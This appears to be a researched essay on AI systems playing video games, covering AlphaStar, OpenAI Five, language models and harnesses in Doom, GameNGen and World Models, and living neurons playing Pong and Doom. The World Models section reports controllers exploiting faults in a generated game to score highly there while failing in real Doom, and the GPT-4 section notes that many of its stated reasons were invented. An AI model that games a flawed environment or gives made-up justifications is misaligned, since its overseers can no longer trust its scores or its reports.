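StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and command up to hundreds of units, and must scout to learn what the enemy is doing. *Learning to Play* puts the number of actions available to a player at around 10⁸.

DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports that imitation alone brought it to the gold league, well below the top. It then improved by reinforcement learning in a "league" of agents. Some of these, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, which then had to learn to fix them. Each agent played up to 200 years' worth of StarCraft in 14 days.

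In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each in private. When DeepMind released the results on 24 January 2019, its researcher David Silver said that no AI had beaten a professional before (Stokel-Walker, 2019, *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II*).

Players soon objected to two of the conditions. AlphaStar could see everything its units could see at once, while a person has to move the camera and sees only one screen at a time. DeepMind had also limited how many actions AlphaStar could take in each five-second period, but AlphaStar could bunch them together. For example, a program limited to 20 actions every five seconds averages at most 240 per minute, but it can take all 20 in one second of fighting, a rate of 1,200 per minute. Such bursts let a player manoeuvre many units separately during a battle, and AlphaStar's skill at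 this was the main complaint.

DeepMind retrained AlphaStar to use a camera, and MaNa beat this version in a live match. One game against a hastily retrained agent is not enough to show how much the earlier version's wider view had helped, but the result gave critics good reason to ask for a longer test.

From July 2019 a new version of AlphaStar played anonymously on the European public servers, against people who had agreed to play it. DeepMind gave it a camera view and stricter limits on its actions. It reached the grandmaster league with each of the game's three races and placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked players, according to results published in *Nature* that October. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* put it in the top 0.15 per cent of about 90,000 players in the region, or roughly the best 135. David Churchill, a computer scientist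 who runs StarCraft tournaments for bots, said it was still not close to world-champion level.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) described its agent as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport "without any game restrictions". That was a fair description of the second test, on the public servers, but not of the first, against the professionals TLO and MaNa. Later accounts sometimes confuse the two. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) credits AlphaStar with defeating professionals in tournaments, but TLO and MaNa lost in private matches, and AlphaStar earned its grandmaster rating on the public servers.

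### Which complaints survived

*Leveling the Playing Field* sorts complaints about such matches into seven kinds: input, output, experience, knowledge, computing power, psychology and common sense. Contests between people regulate mainly the first two, for example with weight classes or bans on programmable mice, and treat the rest as part of a player's skill. A machine that remembers more or never gets nervous can therefore seem unfair, even though a person with the same strengths would be praised. Canaan and his co-authors conclude that a completely fair opponent would have to be practically a human being. They are right, but a match can still answer a narrower question if its conditions are suited to it.

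Complaints about perception hardly apply to Quake III, where human players saw a better picture than the agents. In StarCraft II, they led to a second test, which AlphaStar passed. They still apply to Dota 2, where a person has to click on a unit to read some of its details, while OpenAI Five received everything about every visible unit at every step. A Motherboard article called this "basically cheating". Berner and colleagues did not believe that the difference greatly biased the comparison, but they reported no test of this. Avoiding pixels was reasonable for research on strategy, and it means only that the system did not learn to see the game.

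In response to complaints about reaction time, OpenAI slowed its bots from an average of 80 milliseconds in June 2018 to 217 in the final system. Berner and colleagues compared this with a typical human figure of about 250, but that figure is for ordinary visual reactions. People in the Quake tournament took 559 milliseconds to respond to an opponent mid-game. The two games are different, and the Quake figure includes aiming, but OpenAI Five probably kept a considerable advantage in crowded fights. Cook noticed in 2018 that, even with a 200-millisecond delay, the bots interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people. Only the Quake team measured how much speed and precision contributed to winning.

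People and machines differ most in experience. Someone who plays ten hours a day for ten years accumulates about four years of play, roughly as much as one Quake agent and about a ten-thousandth of what OpenAI Five had. This rules out the claim that the machines learn as efficiently as people, but it does not make their play any weaker.

The human players, however, had little experience of the machines. Dendi and OG each played their opponent in a two-game match. Some people who had more time found weaknesses. The Quake testers did so in six hours, and visitors to The International and a few public teams did so within days. AlphaStar's opponents often did not realise that they were playing a bot, so they did not treat it differently but also could not study it. Short matches therefore probably made all these systems look harder to beat than they were.

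All three systems also relied on human knowledge. AlphaStar learned by imitating people's games, and OpenAI's programmers wrote the rules for what OpenAI Five bought. The Quake agents received the least help, a list of good and bad events. People also rely on what others have worked out, so this counts more against the phrase "from scratch" than against the matches.

The strongest surviving complaint about the Dota 2 match concerns the choice of heroes. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the 117, and only without certain items that let a player control several units. The game OG lost was still difficult, but it was narrower than the one in which OG was world champion. Seventeen heroes allow about 4.9 million pairings of two five-hero teams, while 117 allow about 22 quadrillion. Professionals spend years learning how all these heroes interact, and OG could not use most of that knowledge. OpenAI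 tried to expand the pool to 25 before the match, but the system reached only about the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes. OpenAI considered the problem solvable, then retired the system from competition.

### Scale as a finding

The companies' best general reply is that they kept making the conditions harder and their systems still won in the end, and the record mostly supports this. OpenAI added wards, Roshan and slower reactions, and DeepMind added a camera, stricter limits and, in Quake III, a delay. In both Dota 2 and StarCraft II, the system lost its first public match under stricter conditions, then won or reached a high rating after more training. The easier conditions therefore probably helped, but they don't fully explain the systems' success.

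OpenAI's second reply concerned the method. Its researchers had expected a game with such distant rewards to require new algorithms, especially hierarchical ones that set intermediate goals, but OpenAI reported that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". This is a better answer to Irpan's question than the match with Dendi. Tesauro had shown in backgammon that self-play could produce an expert, but it was far from obvious that a standard method would also work with hidden information, five cooperating heroes and games of 20,000 decisions.

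After the match with OG, Berner and colleagues trained a second system from random weights with the final settings. It took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for the first, and it won more than 98 per cent of its games against the version that had beaten the champions, so the first result was not a lucky run. Scale does not fully explain the success, because the researchers also shaped the rewards, varied the training games and developed ways to carry a trained network over into new versions of the game. They admitted that they had not tested many of these choices separately.

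DeepMind's experience was also different. In Quake III, agents trained by self-play on the game's standard points stopped improving before they reached the level of strong human players. Training a population of agents, learned rewards and a two-speed memory all helped. AlphaStar reached grandmaster level only when its training started from human games. Each Quake agent trained on far less play than OpenAI Five, so some of these additions might have been unnecessary with much more training, but neither company tested this.

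## Large models and Doom, 2024 to 2026

The agents that played Quake III, Dota 2 and StarCraft II each learned a single game through years of simulated practice. Developers train large language models to continue text, and often to interpret pictures, on an enormous collection of material, and the models can then attempt games they have never practised. Researchers and hobbyists have connected such models to Doom since 2024. The first attempts went badly. Later models have finished much longer games, but mostly when the game paused while they generated a reply.

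### GPT-4 on the first level

In *Will GPT-4 Run DOOM?* (2024), Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on "Hangar", Doom's first level, at the middle of the game's five difficulty settings. De Wynter divided the work between two versions of the model. One described each screenshot, including the health and ammunition figures. The other read this description and a history of recent moves, then named a key to press.

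De Wynter wrote four sets of instructions and ran each ten times:

| Instructions | Furthest point reached | Runs ending in death | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and controls | second room | 40% | 60% |
| The same, with a written walkthrough of the level | third room | 90% | 10% |
| The same, with another copy of GPT-4 turning the walkthrough into short-term plans | last room, once | 90% | 10% |
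| The same, with three more copies suggesting moves | door of the last room, once | 80% | 20% |

None of the forty runs finished the level. In the best one, GPT-4 entered the last room and a demon killed it immediately. The average human run took about 450 frames for the whole level, while GPT-4 with the planner spent an average of 559 frames in the first room. Each decision took about a minute even with the simplest instructions, which was too slow for live play.

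GPT-4 usually died in the same way. It shot at a zombie it could see, but once the zombie moved out of view, it carried on as if the zombie had never existed. It then got stuck in a corner, and the zombie shot it from behind. Its instructions were to turn round if it was losing health and could see no enemy, but De Wynter recalled it doing so about twice in 50 to 60 runs. He also asked for a reason with every move, which improved the play, although many of the reasons were invented.

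Hafner's agents of 2016 had the same weakness, but GPT-4 had less excuse, because it had a written history of its recent moves.

De Wynter claimed to be the first to use a language model in a first-person shooter and the first to give one the game's images. He did not claim that GPT-4 was the first program to play Doom, and he cited Lample and Chaplot's earlier agent, Arnold. The result was new because a general-purpose model that people used for writing letters and computer code could also open doors and shoot zombies, with no practice at Doom.

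GPT-4 may have started with some knowledge of Doom, however. OpenAI has not published the model's training data, so de Wynter could only assume that it had never learned to play. Descriptions of Doom's first level are common on the web, and three of his four sets of instructions included one.

The press was far more restrained than it had been about Arnold. In 2016 a HotHardware headline had announced a killer AI that exterminated humans. Its headline for GPT-4 began *OpenAI's GPT-4 Can Play Doom* and continued "But Your Grandma Could Give It A Beat Down". Tom's Hardware ran *GPT-4 can play Doom, badly*. The grandmother comparison came from de Wynter, who had written that his own grandmother had played "wayyy better than this model". Newell had wanted exhibitors to tell visitors how impressed to be. De Wynter did so, and reporters repeated his assessment. HotHardware named no earlier Doom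 agent, but it explained that other successes of this kind had used models trained for the task.

Some of the coverage was still alarmed. Tom's Hardware added in its headline that GPT-4 "doesn't hesitate to shoot humans and demons", and TweakTown's *Microsoft scientist gets AI to play DOOM but then issued a warning* opened with de Wynter's concern about misuse. He had found it worryingly easy to write code that got the model to shoot, and the model had never questioned the instruction. But his prompt began by telling GPT-4 that it was playing a video game from 1993, so its compliance is poor evidence of what it would have done if the targets had been real.

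### A 1.3-million-parameter model against four language models

Two years later, David Golchinfar and two colleagues set out to show that a tiny specialised model could beat large general ones. Their model had 1.3 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while its largest rival of published size had 120 billion. *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* describes a contest in the ViZDoom scenario "defend the center", where monsters approach the player from all sides of a circular arena for up to a minute.

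The software gave the players each frame as a grid of 40 by 25 text characters instead of a picture, with different characters for different levels of brightness, and added a second grid of distances taken from inside the game. Golchinfar played the scenario for about two hours to produce 31,645 training examples, and the small model learned to predict which keys he pressed. It was right on 57.7 per cent of the examples kept aside for testing, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. As in Geisler's experiments, the result was not compared with a tougher baseline. Golchinfar moved forward more than he did anything else, so a program that always predicted "forward" would have beaten 25 per cent.

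A hand-written rule then turned the model's probabilities into actions. The model fired whenever shooting was more than three-quarters as probable as the most likely action. For example, if turning left had a probability of 40 per cent and shooting 32 per cent, the model would do both, because 32 is more than three-quarters of 40.

These were the results (the paper uses "frags" for kills alone):

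| Player | Episodes | Frags | Frags per episode | Average survival, out of 525 steps | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-million-parameter model | 10 | 178 | 17.8 | 388 | 0.03 s |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 81 | 0.9 s |
| Nemotron-120B | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 88 | 8.9 s |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 87 | 13.3 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 0 | 0 | 104 | 0.6 s |

Golchinfar and colleagues summarised this as 178 frags for the small model against 13 for all four language models combined. These totals understate the small model's lead, because it played ten episodes while the language models played 28 between them. Per episode, the small model killed about 38 times as many monsters.

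The conditions heavily favoured the trained agent, though. It had trained in the same arena, with the same display settings, on gameplay from someone trying to kill monsters. The language models had no practice, and their instructions listed the possible moves but no goal, so it is unsurprising that GPT-4o-mini mostly turned on the spot.

All four language models could also read images, but they received only the grids of characters. Golchinfar and colleagues argued that this helped the models, because language models handle text best. But they also argued that language models read such grids badly, because they merge runs of identical characters and lose the layout. The second argument is more convincing, so the test probably understated what these models could do. The test also included none of the strongest models available in April 2026.

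The paper mainly attributed the language models' failure to slowness, on the grounds that a monster could cross the whole arena and attack in the 8.9 seconds Nemotron took to decide. The published figures make this explanation doubtful. Nemotron survived for an average of 88 steps, and 88 decisions at 8.9 seconds each take 13 minutes, but an episode lasts at most one minute of game time, so the game must have waited for each reply. If it did, the language models lost because they chose badly, and slowness had little to do with it.

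The same problem affects a second test, intended to be fairer to slow models, in which each decision lasted for twenty frames instead of four. If the game was already waiting for each decision, this change gave the models no extra time and only made their control less precise. The small model fell to 10 frags in ten episodes, and the language models together scored 6 in 28 episodes. Gemini Flash Lite scored five of those, so the small model's lead over the best language model was 2 to 1, down from 22 to 1.

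A model trained for one arena can clearly beat general models that have never seen it, which is useful to know for anyone who needs a cheap, fast program for a narrow job. Such a win is much weaker evidence of how well language models could play Doom if they were given pictures, a stated goal and a few attempts to learn from.

A developer who publishes as anakin87 soon improved on Golchinfar's small model with an even smaller one. *tiny-doom-defender* describes a network of 1.1 million parameters that uses the last three pictures and its own last two actions, but no distances, to choose whether to turn and whether to fire. The network first learned to imitate a hand-programmed player, much as Parker and Bryant's Quake agents had learned from a teacher program. It then improved through reinforcement learning with PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five. Over 1,000 episodes it averaged 23.12 kills,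 compared with 20.38 for Golchinfar's model. Imitation alone had brought its average to 22.19.

With so many episodes, a gap of 2.74 kills cannot be luck. It looks modest because the scenario limits the number of kills. In ViZDoom's standard version, the player starts with 26 bullets and finds no more, and each monster dies from a single hit. Assuming that neither project changed this, no player can make more than 26 kills. The newer model fell 2.9 kills short of that maximum on average and the older one 5.6, so the newer model roughly halved the shortfall. The scenario tests turning and aiming, and small networks already do this so well that a better agent has almost no room to score higher.

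### What a harness contributes

A language model plays a game through a harness, software that turns the game into input the model can read and the model's output into key presses. The harness can also do part of the playing.

*Claude Plays DOOM* (Skyforest, August 2026) described a project by Andrea Ricci, who had ported Doom to a small circuit board. Ricci's software advances the game a few frames at a time, sends the frames to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet and waits for a command to move or fire. It also measures the distance to the walls in several directions and keeps a text-character map of the places Claude has visited. With this help, Claude mostly described the scene correctly, followed corridors, opened doors and shot at enemies.

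Skyforest wrote that Claude had only the information a human player would get. Human players do get a similar map from Doom itself, but they have to judge distances from the picture, as the bots in the 2016 competition did. Ricci's additions closely match the faults that de Wynter had found in GPT-4. The distances keep Claude from walking into walls, the map records where it has been, and the pauses mean it doesn't have to act quickly. Skyforest reported no score and no run without these aids, so viewers cannot tell from the video how much of the competence is Claude's.

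Other harnesses give models different amounts of help. Grosch's *Can It Run DOOM?* presents a tool that lets programming assistants such as Claude Code play the game. The tool provides the view and reports health, ammunition, kills and the player's exact coordinates as text. By contrast, *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) bans all such aids from a test in which models try to finish commercial games of the 1990s. Models receive the raw screen and a description of the goal and controls. They can keep notes and hold a key down for a chosen time.

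The most valuable aid is usually the pause, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, measured its effect. They built a new shooting game and ran it in two ways. In one, the game waited for each reply. In the other, it advanced at fixed intervals whether or not the model had answered. In the single-player level, the player has five minutes to collect coins and hunt chickens while gun turrets fire at him. The score runs from 0 to 1:

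| Player | Typical reply time | Game waits | Step every 250 ms | Step every 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 s | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Hand-written bot | under 0.001 s | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

When the game paused for each response, Gemini 3.1 Pro played almost perfectly and far outscored the hand-written bot. At the faster of the two fixed speeds, it did less than half as well as the bot. At the slower speed, two much smaller models beat it because they answered sooner.

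These scores depend on the design of the harness as well as on the models. Each reply controlled a single step of the game, and the player stood still until the next reply arrived. The game advanced one step every 40 milliseconds, or about 81 steps during a typical Gemini reply, so Gemini's player was idle for all but one of them. A harness that let the model hold down a key, or that left aiming to a fast conventional program, might have recovered much of the lost score.

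More elaborate software can also worsen a model's play. Wang and colleagues added memory and several stages of reasoning to Gemini 3.1 Pro in a level for four cooperating players. This raised its score when the game paused for each reply, but it also lengthened the typical response time to 5.9 seconds. When the game advanced a step every 40 milliseconds, the plain version did better.

### How the models of autumn 2026 play

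Published failures by language models go out of date quickly. In VideoGameBench, all seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 0 per cent on Doom II because none reached the first checkpoint. The best overall score across ten games was 0.48 per cent, and pausing the game raised the best score only to 1.6 per cent, on a smaller set of games. Those models dated from 2024 and early 2025. No results seem to have been published for models from autumn 2026, so these scores do not show what current models can do.

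Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzles in the form of small games, rose sharply within months. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reported scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 in the spring of 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9 per cent for the company's new model. The scores may come from different portions of the test, but that could hardly explain such a gap. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by the test's organiser, ARC Prize, found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions.

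Astra has also finished Portal, a commercial first-person game in which the player escapes from a series of rooms by linking distant surfaces with a pair of portals. A user called CozyBlaze connected Astra to the game, and Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* reported that it had neither a walkthrough nor scripted help. According to the website tbreak, the game paused while Astra chose each move, the harness supplied the player's coordinates along with screenshots, and the run took 3,336 calls to the software and cost $571. Only about two of the 24 hours were active play, so the waiting averaged roughly 24 seconds per call.

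Portal is a demanding test of some abilities GPT-4 lacked. A player has to understand a three-dimensional space, remember what is out of view and plan several moves ahead. Finishing the game is good evidence that de Wynter's findings no longer describe the best models. It is weaker evidence about shooters, because most of Portal's puzzles have no time limit, and the pauses removed the time pressure from the rest.

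The same model won NetHack, a notoriously difficult turn-based dungeon game, on 21 September 2026. Kenny believed this was the first recorded win by a language model (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). In January Kenny had built a harness by hand, watched several models struggle and concluded that a model would need a meticulously designed interface to win. In September Astra wrote the whole harness itself, including helper programs for tedious tasks and files for its notes, and Kenny did not read it. Astra was allowed to consult any source, even the game's code, and won on its third attempt.

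Separating what a system learned from what people supplied is more complicated when a model writes its own rules. Wu and Tian wrote F1's rules for getting unstuck, so those rules did not come from its training. Rules that a model writes for itself count as part of its ability, although it remains unclear whether the model could play without them.

Real-time games remain harder to assess because the available reports are informal. Fiksdahl (2026), in *I Let ChatGPT Play Crysis*, reported that ChatGPT got one kill in a modern shooter before it died, and judged the result unplayable. Astbury (2026), in *From 8086 to AI*, had an AI player beat a boss in Xenon 2, a spaceship shooter from 1989, but also reported a spaceship that "spent several minutes arguing with a rock" and a decisive lesson about network delays. Each report describes one hobbyist's experience with one setup. Wang and colleagues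 tested more carefully, but they included none of the strongest autumn models and switched off extended reasoning in the models they did test.

A different kind of model may provide the missing combination of speed and generality. Player2's *Pixels2Play V0.3* describes a system built specifically to play many games from the screen. Its developers report that it completed the first level of Doom, which GPT-4 failed to complete, with minimal human intervention, though it still struggles with games that require long planning and memory. Ouyang and colleagues' Player-1 follows a similar approach. Nobody seems to have published a scored test of the strongest general models on Doom's original levels at full speed yet.

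### Neural networks that generate Doom

De Wynter had briefly considered making GPT-4 generate Doom's images as well as respond to them, but he dropped the idea. The model would have had to predict each new frame from the player's commands, without access to the code that moves the enemies. In August 2024 Dani Valevski and colleagues at Google did something very similar with GameNGen, a system that uses a different kind of network to generate Doom's images while a person plays.

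GameNGen is a modified version of Stable Diffusion, a program that creates pictures by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages. The original follows a written description. GameNGen instead follows the last 64 frames and the keys the player pressed, and it estimates

P(next frame | recent frames, recent actions)

The network samples the next frame from its predicted distribution, adds it to the list of recent frames and repeats this about 20 times a second. Small errors would normally accumulate until the image became unrecognizable. To prevent this, Valevski and colleagues added noise to the earlier frames during training, so that the network learned to correct errors in frames it had already generated.

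Ten people compared short clips of the generated game with clips of the real one. They identified the real game 58 per cent of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60 per cent with 3.2-second clips, where guessing would give 50. But the network's record of past play covers only a little over three seconds. It can keep the ammunition count consistent because the number is always on the screen, but it has no reliable way to keep track of a dead monster in a room the player has left.

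GameNGen therefore neither runs Doom in the usual sense nor plays it. It imitates the game's responses.

Other networks had done this before, and with Doom. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used a ViZDoom scenario in which the player dodges fireballs. They collected 10,000 games from a player acting at random and trained a network to compress each picture into a short list of numbers, z. A second, recurrent network with memory h learned to predict the next list:

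P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

where a is the action. The second network also predicted whether the player would die, so it could stand in for the whole game. Ha and Schmidhuber then evolved a very simple controller, a weighted sum of z and h, entirely inside this generated version of Doom, and moved it to the real one. There it survived for 1,092 steps on average, or about 31 seconds, well over the 750 steps that counted as solving the task.

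An agent can also exploit the faults of a generated game. When the setting that controlled randomness in the network's predictions was very low, the generated monsters failed to shoot. Controllers trained under those conditions survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the imitation but only 193 in real Doom, slightly worse than a random player's 210. Allowing more randomness made the imitation harder and the resulting controller much better.

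Two years after *World Models*, Nvidia's GameGAN generated Pac-Man and the same fireball scenario. It used a separate memory to keep the scenery consistent when a player returned to a place.

Valevski and colleagues acknowledged these predecessors and printed images from both beside their own. The earlier images were small and blurred and showed one simple room. GameNGen produced recognisable levels with doors, weapons and working health and ammunition displays, over much longer periods of play. It improved the picture quality and covered more of the game, but the first neural imitation of Doom had appeared six years earlier.

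Training the network also required the original game and a program that could play it. There would have been too few recordings of human play, so Valevski and colleagues trained a conventional reinforcement-learning agent in ViZDoom and recorded its games. Because they wanted variety more than skill, they kept recordings from throughout its training, including early games it played badly. *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* notes that the agent was trained with PPO and that the image network learned from 70 million frames of its play.

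## Living neurons and a simulated fly brain play Doom, 2022 to 2026

The neural networks that had played Doom by 2024 were computer programs based only loosely on the brain. Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind the Doom video of February 2026, uses living neurons. In 2022 it published a controlled experiment in which neurons controlled a simple version of Pong and improved slightly. For Doom there are a video and public code but no comparable results, and a conventional learning program did at least part of the work. In September 2026 hobbyists connected Doom to a computer simulation based on the wiring of a fruit fly's brain.

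### Pong in a dish

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, describe growing neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes, which can both stimulate cells and record their activity. *Playing Brains*, an ethics paper about the experiment, puts the number of cells at about a million per chip. The neurons controlled the paddle in a loop:

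1. Eight electrodes stimulated one region of the culture. The choice of electrode represented the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, represented its distance.
2. The computer measured activity in the regions it had assigned to "up" and "down" and moved the paddle accordingly.
3. If the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes pulsed together for a tenth of a second, in the same way every time.
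4. If the paddle missed, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

Neurons in a dish can't be rewarded with points, so the experiment needed another kind of reward. Its design was based on the free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of the co-authors. The principle holds that living systems act to make their input more predictable. If that is right, the cells should come to favour activity that keeps the ball in play, because misses bring random stimulation. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* offers a more mechanical explanation. Connections between neurons grow stronger when the same patterns of firing recur. Regular stimulation lets this happen, while random stimulation gives the cells no stable pattern to reinforce.

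Each session lasted 20 minutes. Kagan and colleagues ran 239 sessions with 20 cultures, and 160 control sessions of three kinds: chips with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle without any information about the ball, and a simulated paddle moved by random noise. Only the cultures that received the information hit the ball significantly more often in the last fifteen minutes than in the first five. Cognitive Wonderland gives these approximate figures for the size of the effect:

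| Measure | By chance | Cultures after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Balls missed without a single hit | 50–55% | 48–50% |
| Average hits before a miss | 0.7–0.9 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Long rallies | 4–10% | 10–12% |

If every ball is equally easy to return, an average of 0.8 hits per rally means the paddle returns 44 per cent of balls, and an average of 1.05 means it returns 51 per cent. A one-line program that moved the paddle towards the ball would probably return nearly all of them. Part of the human cells' improvement was recovery from a bad start, since they did worse in the first five minutes than chips with no cells. The human cells still finished with longer rallies than every control group.

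A second experiment tested whether the feedback mattered. After a miss, some cultures received noise, some received four seconds of silence, and for others the ball bounced back and play continued. Only the cultures that received noise improved significantly during a session. All three groups received the same information about the ball, so the way it reached the cells probably did not cause the improvement. However, scores did not rise significantly over three days of testing, so whatever the cells learned may not have lasted.

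The result from the silent condition fits the theory poorly. Kagan and colleagues used disorder in the cells' activity as a stand-in for surprise, and it rose more after silence than after noise. If neurons learn by avoiding surprise, silence should have worked at least as well as noise. Kagan and colleagues warned, however, that disorder in the cells need not match disorder in the signal. The experiment is good evidence of a small learning effect, but weaker evidence that avoiding surprise caused it.

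### The argument over "sentience"

The title of the Pong paper said that neurons "exhibit sentience". The paper defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which is far less than most readers would take the word to mean. The neurologist Steven Novella objected in *Brain Cells Playing Pong* (2022) that the flat network of cells was not thinking or feeling anything and had no idea what it was doing. He also doubted that it was playing Pong, because he saw the game as "essentially just a metaphor" for stimulation and responses that could have represented hundreds of other things.

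Novella's criticism of "sentience" is convincing, because the word is accurate only under a special definition and will mislead anyone who reads only the title. His point about Pong applies to any program that receives numbers instead of a picture, including TD-Gammon, and few people would deny that TD-Gammon played backgammon.

Novella complained that the media had turned a modest advance into a breakthrough, but he too seems to have overstated what was new. He wrote that closing the loop between input and output in a dish was "the new bit", but Kagan and colleagues cited earlier closed-loop work with cultured cells. *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (Buntz, 2026) traces the field to Steve Potter's laboratory at Georgia Tech, which began building robots controlled by cultured rat neurons around 1999. In 2004 Thomas DeMarse of the University of Florida used 25,000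 rat neurons to fly a simulated F-22 fighter.

By 2026 Kagan was wording his claims more carefully. He told Scientific American that the neuron culture that played Doom was not "anything even as complex as an insect", and that asking whether it enjoyed the game was like asking whether a computer likes its reward function.

### One decision in the Doom system

Sean Cole, an independent researcher, built the Doom player after Cortical Labs organised a hackathon with Stanford University. The neurons lived in the company's CL1, a device that keeps them alive and connects them to a computer. Cole, in *doom-neuron*, the public code with its explanatory notes, gives enough detail to follow one decision:

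1. ViZDoom supplies a picture of 320 by 240 pixels. The program also measures the distance to the walls along 12 lines, so the system does not play from pixels alone.
2. A small convolutional network, the encoder, turns this information into a pattern of stimulation, setting how fast and how strongly to pulse each group of electrodes.
3. The training computer sends the pattern to the CL1, which stops any stimulation still in progress and delivers the new pulses.
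4. The neurons, about 200,000 of them, respond by firing. The CL1 counts these spikes for each group of electrodes and sends the counts back.
5. A second piece of software, the decoder, turns the counts into an action such as moving, turning or attacking.

In the version shown in the video, the decoder scored each action with a weighted sum of the spike counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that one group of electrodes records 6 spikes and another records 2. With weights of 0.5 and −0.2, attacking scores 2.6. With weights of 0.1 and 0.4, turning left scores 1.4, so the system favours attacking.

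The game then produces a reward or a penalty. The software uses it to adjust the encoder and decoder with PPO, the learning method behind OpenAI Five, and the cells receive feedback stimulation based on it, as they did in Pong. Cole's program can strengthen this stimulation when the result differs from the software's prediction, as measured by the temporal-difference error. The signal meant to teach the neurons therefore depends partly on estimates that the software has learned.

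TechRadar's *Can it play Doom?*, following Cortical Labs' video, described a simpler arrangement in which a monster on the left of the screen leads certain electrodes to stimulate the left of the sensory area. This resembles the fixed scheme used for Pong. In Cole's code, the encoder learns its own scheme, and no rule assigns a particular meaning to any electrode. The difference matters because a trained encoder can identify what the picture contains, and even select a response, before any neuron fires.

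### Why the encoder learns by policy gradient

Programmers usually train a chain of networks by backpropagation, which works backwards through every step to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the final result. This requires a formula for each step, and nobody has one for how a culture of living neurons will respond to a pulse. The calculation can therefore go back through the decoder but not through the cells.

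Cole avoided the problem by treating the stimulation as an action. The encoder picks a pattern of stimulation at random, and training makes that pattern more or less probable depending on the outcome, as it did with the key presses of the Doom agents F1 and Clyde. This update requires no formula for how the neurons respond, and it works the same way whether a brain culture or a bundle of wires connects the encoder to the decoder. For example, if 30 pulses a second on one group of electrodes tends to lead to a shot when a monster is in front of the player, and the shot earns a reward, the encoder will send that pattern more often in similar scenes.

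This is why Cognitive Wonderland compared the cells to a bad game controller. In its description, the learning program has eight buttons that it presses to make the neurons press one of seven others.

Living cells also slow the training down. Cole's default settings collect 2,048 decisions before each update. At ten decisions a second, a rate he gives in one of his examples, that takes almost three and a half minutes. Without neurons, ViZDoom can produce that many in seconds.

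### Did the neurons learn, or only pass the signal on?

Cole anticipated the suspicion that the software did all the learning, and responded with two tests. The system learned nothing when he replaced the spike counts with zeros or random numbers, and the reward still rose when he kept the encoder from changing. He published no figures for either test.

Neither result shows that the neurons learned. The decoder in the video was a weighted sum with no constant term, so if every count is zero, every action scores zero whatever the weights are, and the agent can only act at random, however long it trains. Random numbers contain no information about the game, so the decoder could learn at most a fixed habit from them, such as shooting often. The tests do show that information about the game reached the decoder through the cells, but plain wires in place of the cells would also have passed.

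Freezing the encoder is a better test, because any improvement can then come only from the cells and the decoder. But the decoder can still learn in Cole's default settings, and he does not report freezing it too. Cognitive Wonderland accepted that the result meant the neurons were learning something, but the result does not establish this. If the cells respond fairly consistently to the encoder's fixed signals, the decoder can improve by learning what the responses mean.

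| Test | What cells that only pass on the signal would produce | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros instead of spikes | no learning | no learning (Cole, no figures) |
| Random numbers instead of spikes | little or no learning | no learning (Cole, no figures) |
| Encoder frozen | improvement through the decoder | improvement (Cole, no figures) |
| Encoder and decoder both frozen | no improvement | none published |
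| Software controls the game directly | play at least as good | worse play (Scientific American, no figures) |

Freezing both pieces of software would be the decisive test. If the reward still rose, but only when the cells received feedback, the neurons would have to be responsible for the improvement.

The last row of the table contains the strongest claim anyone has made for the neurons. Scientific American reported that the combined system "outperformed the algorithm running on its own", which suggested that the cells contributed to the learning. It gave no scores, and Cognitive Wonderland looked for a comparison of the two and found none. The claim may refer to Cole's runs with zeros or random numbers. If so, the algorithm was not running on its own in any useful sense, because its connection to the game had been cut.

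Even a real advantage could mean either that the cells learned something about Doom or that they might have helped a small decoder just by transforming the signal. *CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026), Cortical Labs' description of the CL1's programming interface, mentions reservoir computing, in which researchers use a culture's natural response to transform a signal.

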